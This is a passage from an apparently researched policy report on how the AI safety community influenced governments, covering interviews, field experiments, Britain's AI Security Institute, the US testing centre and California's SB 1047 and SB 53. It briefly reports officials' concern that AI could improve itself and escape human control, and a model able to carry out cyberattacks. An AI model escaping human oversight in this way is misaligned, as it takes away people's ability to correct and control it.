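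One paper begins with an imaginary student who wants to do something about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and keeps reading safety papers posted on the forums. By then the same community has influenced the student's reading, career and idea of good evidence.

Each of the four places helps set a standard of proof. Forum readers vote on posts, so an argument can become widely accepted without journal review. Forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers earn trust on questions whose answers are unknown, although nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction. The sponsor of a prize picks the question and the judges, and the winning entries show newcomers what the community finds persuasive.

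The ethnographers also attributed some of the network's growth in 2022 to the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed within a year, when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The community survived, which suggests that it did not depend on any single donor.

This is useful evidence of cohesion, the quality that Cross thought made expert communities persuasive. The network's members had no common professional training, but forums and career advice partly made up for that. It is weaker evidence of influence on governments. The ethnographers wrote that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to this community for solutions, but they had studied the places where the ideas formed, not the offices that received them. They also chose not to study rival groups in depth, such as researchers on discrimination and surveillance,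 so their work can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Their definition of an epistemic community is also looser than Haas's, so a network that meets it may not meet his.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) responds to their worry that such a community becomes a monoculture with shared blind spots. He reads their account as showing a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes replacing some of that trust with checks. Under his code of eight principles, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failed results and disclose their funding. They would also have to get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. Navaie thinks a close community does less harm if outsiders can test its claims.

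He has some evidence that such checks are rare. He examined ten papers on alignment, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Nine did discuss their limitations properly. He coded the papers alone and calculated that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He also had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, so the result may apply to AI research in general.

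Navaie also scored eight well-known papers against his code, seven of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. The weaknesses he found reflect on the companies at least as much as on the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied. He calls the code a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

Even perfect replication would solve only part of the problem, because it shows whether an answer is right but not whether a community is asking too narrow a set of questions. If everyone in a field assumes that the main danger is a model escaping control, they can check one another's work scrupulously and still neglect other dangers. Navaie discusses a more radical critic, Williams, who warned in 2025 that deference to high-status members could stifle new ideas and wanted a much wider range of people to take part. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, makes the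 milder point that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

The lack of outside checks matters for policy because an official in 2023 had few ways to test what the network told her. She could ask who else believed it, but many people in a close community did.

### What policymakers said before ChatGPT

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society and companies. The interviews took place between late 2019 and the end of 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. They covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were prepared,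 and the obstacles to preparing.

Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes. They called the first "scepticism", meaning that officials doubted whether existing institutions could cope with the danger, not that they doubted the danger itself. Someone who had written AI policy said of a sudden international crisis involving AI, "I'm not sure…what the response would be". Several interviewees thought governments would improve matters only after a disaster. One senior adviser said in late 2019 that the world would probably prepare for pandemics after one had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism.

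The second theme, realism, was about power and incentives. Governments look after their own citizens first, agencies compete for budgets, and officials respond to the day's news. But interviewees did not think this explained everything. One former government researcher blamed a lack of time, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

Under the third theme, influence, the interviewees were more hopeful that individuals could change policy, mainly by getting involved early and supplying wording for others to use. An interviewee with United Nations experience said "you can rarely make a difference on issues where political positions have already crystallised". Another, who worked to influence legislators, described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress who did not care much about the subject. Together they changed a small piece of wording in a directive, and as a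 result a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of one such risk.

The last theme was governance outside government, such as codes of conduct and technical standards. Nathan and Hyams added that people who fund research and advocacy have some leverage over future policy.

Interviewees disagreed about whether to speak of catastrophe. One said such talk "scares" senior leaders, and thought "tail end risk mitigation" would fit better with what officials already did. Another hoped to be able to tell a general, within three to five years, "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without sounding like someone stockpiling food for doomsday. Roughly within that timeframe, in May 2023, Sunak put his name to a statement about "existential threats". Some caution remained, and that June Clifford was still advising effective altruists not to hype apocalyptic risks to policymakers.

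The main advantage of these interviews is that they predate ChatGPT, so the interviewees could not have been exaggerating their role in the events of 2023. The interviews also make it possible to check the interviewees' predictions. Those who expected governments to act only after a disaster were wrong about AI, at least for the first steps. In 2023 the British government set up a testing body and hosted a summit, although there had been no AI catastrophe.

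The sample is small and probably favours people already interested in the subject, because Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others. This method did reach some very senior people. Some of the interviews took place in the first months of Covid-19, when doubts about preparedness were to be expected. They did not claim that their findings applied to policymakers in general.

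Readers should be cautious about these answers, because people asked what is wrong with policymaking don't often blame themselves. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees named no obstacles to good governance at the level of the individual, only opportunities. They also tended not to suggest reforms to their own institutions, and mostly looked for progress outside government.

### What experts said about the companies

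Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked about regulatory capture in the United States, including what it would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

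Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting policymakers to work on one problem rather than another. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies gain influence over scholars by funding or employing them. These counts reflect which methods come readily to experts' minds, not how often each method succeeds, and people who agree to an interview about capture have usually thought about it already.

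The list includes agenda-setting and paying for research, which critics also accuse the network's funders of, so it describes how anyone with money and expertise works on a new subject. To tell the two sides apart, a researcher has to compare what each asked for, which the records on licensing and SB 1047 make possible.

Wei and colleagues' interview findings are consistent with an older study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) that did not rely on opinion. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on the evidence that public comments bring to regulators, cites both. Yackee and Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on US agencies' draft rules with the final rules. They found that agencies moved towards what business commenters wanted and did not appear to move towards other groups. If AI policy follows the same pattern, the network should have done better with politicians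 and advisers in 2023 than it would in routine rulemaking, where companies file long comments and few others do.

### Why interviewees overstate or hide influence

Nearly everyone interviewed about policy influence has a reason to shade the answer, and the reasons differ. A think tank that needs next year's grant has to tell its donors that it matters, but it may tell a journalist that it only offered comments, because a charity that writes government policy invites accusations of capture. Officials prefer to say that the minister decided, while ministers like to present the idea as their own.

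Sincere accounts can also conflict, as may have happened with RAND's part in the executive order. An adviser who briefs a minister may not know who else spoke to the minister before the decision. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought that a slight change in how a future adviser saw the world might be "the most influential thing that I will have done", but added, "I'll never know."

Anonymity makes interviewees franker but their claims harder to check. The story about the congressional aide is specific enough to test, since there must be a directive with the altered wording and a matching budget line. But outsiders cannot look for them, because Nathan and Hyams protected the source's identity.

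Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, such as Belfield's remark in 2023 that think tanks like his had not got any better at lobbying. So do answers about facts, such as who sent which draft on what date, because researchers can check them against other people's separate accounts and against documents. Reporters most often ask people how influential they were, but that question produces the least reliable answers.

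### Trials with legislators and mayors

An experiment avoids the problem of motive by not asking anyone about influence. The researcher randomly chooses which officials receive some information, then compares what they do with what the other officials do. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should be alike in everything else, such as party and workload.

Three teams have run field experiments with serving politicians. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to e-mail every US state legislature. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two trials with Brazilian mayors and officials. Adam Zelizer briefed legislators in an unnamed southern state, work he described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. The table gives the first two teams'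 designs.

| Trial | Who took part | Treatment | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, e-mails | More than 7,300 US state legislative offices, late 2021 | A story about AI, or expert information with a fact sheet | Background on the think tank and a link to its website | Clicks on links; registering for or attending a webinar | Engagement 34% higher for stories, 28% higher for expert information |
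| Hjort and colleagues, beliefs | 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities | The result of one randomly chosen trial of an early childhood programme | The official's own earlier estimate | New estimate of the programme's effect; price the official would pay to see the result | Estimates moved towards the result; average price about $36 |
| Hjort and colleagues, adoption | 1,818 Brazilian mayors, from late 2016 | Invitation to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay tax | No invitation | Whether the municipality used the letters 15 to 24 months later | 32% without an invitation; 10 points higher for mayors who attended |

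The Schiffs wrote six e-mails, each combining one of three kinds of content (a story, expert information or the think tank's background) with one of two themes, the technological race with other countries or the ethics of AI. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Legislators responded to the ethics theme as much as to the technological race theme, regardless of party.

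Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, say that they had not expected stories to do as well as expertise. Haas's theory would not suggest it either, because it holds that experts persuade by knowing more. But the percentages are relative, which makes the effects look larger than they are. If 120 of the roughly 2,400 offices that got the plain e-mail had responded, about 154 would have responded to expert information and about 161 to stories. The gap between the last two could easily be luck, so the safest reading is that both worked better than the plain e-mail.

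### Why a click is not a vote

Clicking a link in an e-mail is weak evidence that a legislator would vote for a bill. A click takes a few seconds and nobody sees it, whereas a vote is public, annoys some people and has to be defended at the next election. The person who clicked may also have been an aide, since the e-mails went to offices, or an opponent who wanted to know what the other side was saying.

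The comparison in the Schiffs' experiment favoured the treatment. Treated offices received something interesting about AI, while the others received a description of an organisation. In a real legislative fight, lawmakers also hear from opponents. When Californian lawmakers voted on SB 1047 in August 2024, they had heard from OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and the Chamber of Commerce as well as the bill's sponsors. An experiment in which only one side makes its case shows that politicians can be reached, but it provides little evidence about which side would win.

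Zelizer measured something closer to a vote, the positions legislators took on 16 real bills. He prepared briefings on the bills for a caucus, a group of legislators who organise around a shared interest, and met about 75 members. He briefed each member on four of the bills, chosen at random, and compared their positions on those with their positions on the other 12. The Niskanen Center introduced the result as an optimistic account of lawmakers. But caucus members have already chosen their subject and trust their own staff, so they are more receptive than the average legislator would be to a stranger warning about AI.

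The Schiffs' trial tested e-mails about competition and ethics, which other groups were already discussing. None mentioned extinction or the loss of human control, so the trial does not show how officials respond to the network's own message. The best available guide is the disagreement among Nathan and Hyams's interviewees about whether that message frightens people off.

### Whether research changes what governments do

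The Brazilian trials go further than the Schiffs' because a mayor can adopt the policy. Mayors in Brazil are directly elected and control matters such as primary schools and local taxes. The national association of municipalities, which represents thousands of local governments and trains their mayors, let the economists work through its convention.

In the first trial, officials guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores, then said how many lottery tickets for a trip to the United States they would give up to see the result of a real study. On average they moved their estimates towards the study's result, and gave more weight to larger studies, but it made no difference whether the study came from a rich or a poor country. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials listened only to results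 they already agreed with.

The second trial dealt with an inexpensive policy, letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Only 37.9% of the 881 invited mayors, about 334, attended the session. If attending raised adoption by 10 percentage points, the session led about 33 more municipalities to adopt the letters, an increase of just under 4 points across all those invited. By a rough calculation, without adjusting for differences between towns, a gap that small between groups of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten, and the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

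The effect lasted well over a year, which is longer than most experiments with politicians can measure. Hjort and colleagues found that beliefs had shifted among the mayors' tax officials too, so the idea had spread inside the town hall. They noted that mayors might instead have adopted the letters because they had not heard of them before or because the session put tax on their minds, and that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have worked equally well. They also said that people might respond differently to a local think tank than to a trusted association and well-known universities.

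Applying this to AI takes some care, because the Brazilian mayors were weighing evidence from trials of reminder letters, which nobody lobbies against. In 2023 officials had almost no trials on whether AI helps people build weapons, and RAND did not publish its own until after Biden had signed his executive order on AI. Sunak and Biden had to act on expert judgement about something that had not happened.

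### Where interviews and experiments agree

Despite their different methods, these studies mostly support the finding that officials respond to information when they don't yet have a settled view. The Schiffs got more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that influence comes early, before parties have taken sides. The officials Hjort and colleagues studied moved their estimates only part of the way towards the new evidence, so those with a firm old estimate would naturally move less.

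In the Schiffs' trial, legislatures with more resources engaged far more than those that meet for a few weeks a year. The best audience was a well-resourced body that had not thought much about AI, which describes the British government in the spring of 2023 fairly well.

The same result limits what the network can claim. If officials without a view respond to a story about a wrongful arrest as readily as to expert facts, then their openness helps whoever reaches them first, and in 2023 that included companies and civil rights groups. The openness also does not last. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States "appeared bipartisan", and they trace how partisan triggers changed that.

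### Why nobody can replay a summit

A field experiment could not test whether the network influenced the decision to hold the Bletchley summit, because one prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made that decision once. It would need many prime ministers, some who had met the network's members and some who had not. Hjort and colleagues needed 1,818 mayors to detect an effect of a few percentage points.

Using whole countries doesn't solve this problem. A year before the Bletchley summit, a researcher could have chosen 14 of the 28 countries that would attend at random and sent them the network's best advocates. If none of the other 14 created a testing institute, at least five of the briefed countries would have to create one before the researcher could rule out chance by the usual standard. The groups would also influence each other, because ministers read one another's speeches and copy one another's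 institutes. And the network's members would have to stay away from the other 14 governments throughout the trial.

The 50 state legislatures are a more realistic place to test the network's influence, because they consider AI bills every year and Zelizer's design would work there. A researcher could brief randomly chosen legislators on real bills about frontier AI, include the opponents' case in only some of the briefings, and then count co-sponsors and votes. This would not explain why Sunak changed his taskforce's purpose in the spring of 2023, but it would show whether warnings of catastrophe move politicians who have also heard the opponents' case.

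## Before and after changes of government: what lasted

Of the leaders who took up catastrophic risk in 2023, only Newsom is still in office. Keir Starmer's Labour Party defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026. If the network had depended on a few sympathetic leaders, its policies should have disappeared when those leaders left. Readers can check whether they did without knowing who said what in private.

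Comparing policy before and after a change of government is a rough test, because AI technology and the rivalry with China changed in the same years. The table shows where things stood at the start of December 2026.

| Policy | Body | Rule | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Survives as the AI Security Institute, with more money and staff | Never had one; companies choose whether to share their models | Narrower language from 2025; loss of control back on the prime minister's agenda in late 2026 |
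| Bletchley summit | Summits continue under other names; the scientific report and the network of institutes also continue | The declaration never had legal force | Faded from the summits in 2025; survives in the report |
| Executive Order 14110 | The US testing institute survives under its third name, without a permanent head | The duty to report ended with the order in January 2025 | Came back in 2026, mostly under security officials |
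| SB 1047 | Its proposed board never existed | Vetoed; the duties to disclose became law in 2025 as SB 53 | Survives in state law and in bills before Congress |

### Britain's institute after Sunak

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the testing bodies before most of these changes. Britain's had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and neither had any power to regulate.

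In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the British AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa believes its purpose changed as well. Phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" disappeared from the institute's public materials, and she argues that the British and American bodies now deal only with security, meaning protection against hostile outsiders.

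She is right about what disappeared, but bias and fairness were mainly the concerns of the network's critics. Judging by the AI Security Institute's budget, the subject the network cared about most outlasted the change of name. In February 2026 the institute announced that funding for its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, had reached £27 million. Alignment research has little to do with defending against hostile outsiders.

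The institute also grew. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has almost six times the funding of the American body, which has about $15 million this year, and more than three times the staff. That implies nearly $90 million a year. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the site is close to the network. The Associated Press's figures, which leave out a federal loan to the American body, imply about $80 million.

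Its leaders come partly from the network and partly from the intelligence services. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, worked at GovAI before leading OpenAI's governance team, and also advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A minister with no interest in extinction risk could still see the use of a body run by an intelligence official.

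The institute's weakness is that it depends on others for models to test. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can carry out cyberattacks. The Trump administration later blocked foreign testers from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Anthropic also withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

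A law could have ended that dependence, and Labour had promised one. Its 2024 manifesto offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but no bill had appeared by the end of the following year, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. Burnham had not produced one either when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* covered the subject that autumn. In October Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, responded that he had announced "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

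The only bill aimed squarely at the most advanced systems would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to override human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. In 2023, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had accused others in the field of being subservient to AI companies. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law.

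### What changed Burnham's mind

When Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that he had inherited most of the tools he needed and that his first few months would decide whether Britain used them. Cavanaugh was then a summer fellow at GovAI, so the praise for the institute came from a sympathetic source. Burnham seems to have had other priorities. In July, AI looked "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

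On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was nearing a tipping point at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The recent Budget had put £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI, but the money also has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

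In the letter, officials wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). A body that Sunak founded appears to have persuaded a Labour prime minister to take up the concern that led to its creation.

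A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions shortly beforehand complicates this account. Burnham believed the attackers had used AI tools. Tom Ough of UnHerd, whom The Week also quotes, credited both the attack and the letter. The attack probably explains the timing, but on its own it would have drawn Burnham's attention to hackers. The idea that AI might escape human control was in the institute's letter, and he repeated it.

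### Summits that changed their subject

The summits moved away from AI safety faster than the institute did. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. France hosted the next meeting in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that US Vice President JD Vance told delegates there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. India held the following meeting in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit.

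Araujo and colleagues noted in October 2024, before Trump's election, that France was reshaping the summit around innovation, so his return can't be the whole explanation for that change. The summits have no permanent staff, so the host government can choose the subject.

Two products of Bletchley had people working on them between meetings. One was a shared scientific report on AI safety, which the British government had proposed and its technology department provided operational support for. About 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, with a panel of representatives from some thirty countries, including China and the United States. A second edition followed in 2026, and both editions cover loss of control alongside fraud, bias and job losses.

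Other governments also copied the British institute, and Rachovitsa counts seven more. When American and British officials proposed a new name for the institutes' joint network, the other members refused, and the Americans then stayed away from two rounds of joint testing. But by February 2026 the members were calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety". The agreements Britain signed that year with the Australian and German governments still used the word.

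### The American institute under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the testing institute that Biden's Commerce Department had set up alongside it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long. He also told the centre to look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems.

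CAISI's daily work changed less than its name. Its main task was still to test the most advanced models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (May 2026). That month CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and companies often removed a model's safeguards so that testers could see its full abilities. Paul Christiano, who had sat on the British taskforce's first advisory board, was CAISI's head of AI safety, Transformer reports.

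In other respects the centre was in trouble. In April the White House had forced out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, reports that Burns's successor had also left and that the centre still had no permanent head. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Its annual appropriation was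 $10 million, as in 2024.

Work continued nonetheless. In October, Scale AI published a test of models' risks in chemistry through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Testing in 2023 and in 2026

Under Biden's order, AI companies reported to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave security officials a larger role in evaluating models. Some officials complained that it told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Analysts expected security agencies to share less with outside researchers than CAISI had.

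The administration had considered going further. In May, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared one idea for vetting models before release to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. That summer, the White House was still pursuing voluntary standards.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of several technology companies, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists what the companies promised. The table compares the accord with Biden's order and CAISI's agreements.

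| | Biden's order (2023) | CAISI's agreements (May 2026) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports | Voluntary | Voluntary, "morally binding" |
| Who tests | The developer | Government staff | The developer's monitoring team, and outside assessors it hires |
| Who receives the results | Commerce Department | CAISI and the developer | A committee of the company's board |
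| Subjects named | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; national security | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unauthorised access to systems |
| Official power to hold back a model | None | None | None |

Officials learned more from CAISI's testing than from Biden's order because government staff examined the model themselves, though a company could end the arrangement. The accord gives officials the least information, because a company can meet all its terms without telling the government anything. The administration also hasn't said how it will check compliance.

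In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, Transformer reports, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. In 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott had wanted officials to have this kind of "red light." These actions suggest that existing law allowed more than Biden's drafters had attempted, at least while nobody challenged the restrictions in court.

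CAISI, the network's institution, played little part in these decisions. It seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, but Transformer describes a contest among the treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff, business leaders and others, in which the test results counted for little. Officials arrived at something like Alstott's red light after they saw what Mythos could do, and they used a law designed for other purposes.

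### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, led it with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. They also wrote that evidence had grown since the veto that AI could help people make weapons.

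Senator Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
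| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Write it, publish an edited copy, follow it | The same, under the name "frontier AI framework" |
| Release | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; publish a report with each new model |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
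| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks on the largest | No rule |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
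| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models | No new body; the state emergency office receives reports |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, if money is available | The same |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped the provisions that could have stopped a release or made a company build something it did not want. The maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that used $200 million of computation in training fell from $20 million to $1 million. SB 53 still has some force because it makes it illegal for a company to violate its own published plan.

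SB 53 has both features that Newsom criticised in his veto message. It uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill, makes no distinction for models used in high-risk settings, and applies most of its duties to fewer companies. Unless Newsom changed his mind, his stated objections therefore can't have been decisive. The more obvious difference between the two bills is how much they require of companies.

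Anthropic also got more of what it wanted in 2025 than in 2024. SB 53 met all five of the requests that Wiener had refused outright in 2024, with an exemption for lawful federal activity in place of the military exemption Anthropic had requested, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom and his working group also preferred a lighter law, so the change was not due to Anthropic alone. Still, the law that the network's allies won in 2025 was closer to Anthropic's 2024 letter than to their own 2024 bill.

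In June 2025, New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban and bring the act into line with California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and added an oversight office in its financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers in 2026 and plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

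### An idea with known authors

Another Californian bill of 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, can be traced unusually clearly to an earlier proposal. In 2019, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. SB 813 would have allowed the state to approve private bodies that certify developers, and would have given certified companies some protection from lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the bill.

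Ball (2025) worked out the reasoning in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* while he was a fellow at Fathom. A developer could opt in to oversight by a private body that checks whether it meets a higher standard of care. In return, nobody could sue it under ordinary injury law over a customer's misuse of its model. The government would authorise several such bodies so that different methods could compete. Certifiers might compete by being lenient, so Ball proposed safeguards against that.

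He also argued that thresholds for models go out of date. Developers had begun to improve models through extra training after the main run, and some of the resulting "reasoning" models were at the frontier without crossing the thresholds. He favored regulating the company instead of the model, and SB 53's revenue test partly takes this approach.

SB 813 didn't pass in 2025, but licensed private auditors appeared in a House discussion draft in June 2026. Under that draft, CAISI would license the auditors and the largest developers would have to hire them, whereas Ball had wanted participation to be voluntary. Ball belonged to free-market institutes and was not part of the network's core. He thanked Nathan Calvin, who had worked for SB 1047's sponsors, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought the bill.

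### Attempts to override the states

No change of governor tested SB 53, but Republicans in Washington tried to pre-empt state laws like it, that is, to displace them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

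Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 his staff asked Congress to pass a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

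Colorado was the only state to weaken its AI law much. Its 2024 act addressed a present harm, discrimination by automated systems. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the governor signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled. California's law on catastrophic risk stayed in force.

The campaign to pre-empt state AI laws also brought California's rules into Congress, because its backers had to offer federal duties in exchange for Democratic votes. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the House draft, which would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with over $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a "frontier AI framework", and a catastrophe would have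 meant death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The phrase and the figures come from SB 53. The draft would also have required outside audits every six months. SB 1047 had included outside audits, but SB 53 did not.

The same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws and letting stricter ones stand. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte once Democrats control the House in January.

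### Why some things lasted

Biden's reporting duty ended with one signature, while ending SB 53 would require legislators to repeal it or Congress to override it. Legal form mattered about as much as one would expect for rules, but it explains much less about the two testing bodies, which have no statute behind them and still outlived the governments that founded them. Patashnik's argument about people's stake in a reform explains their survival better, since it implied that they would outlast the reporting duty.

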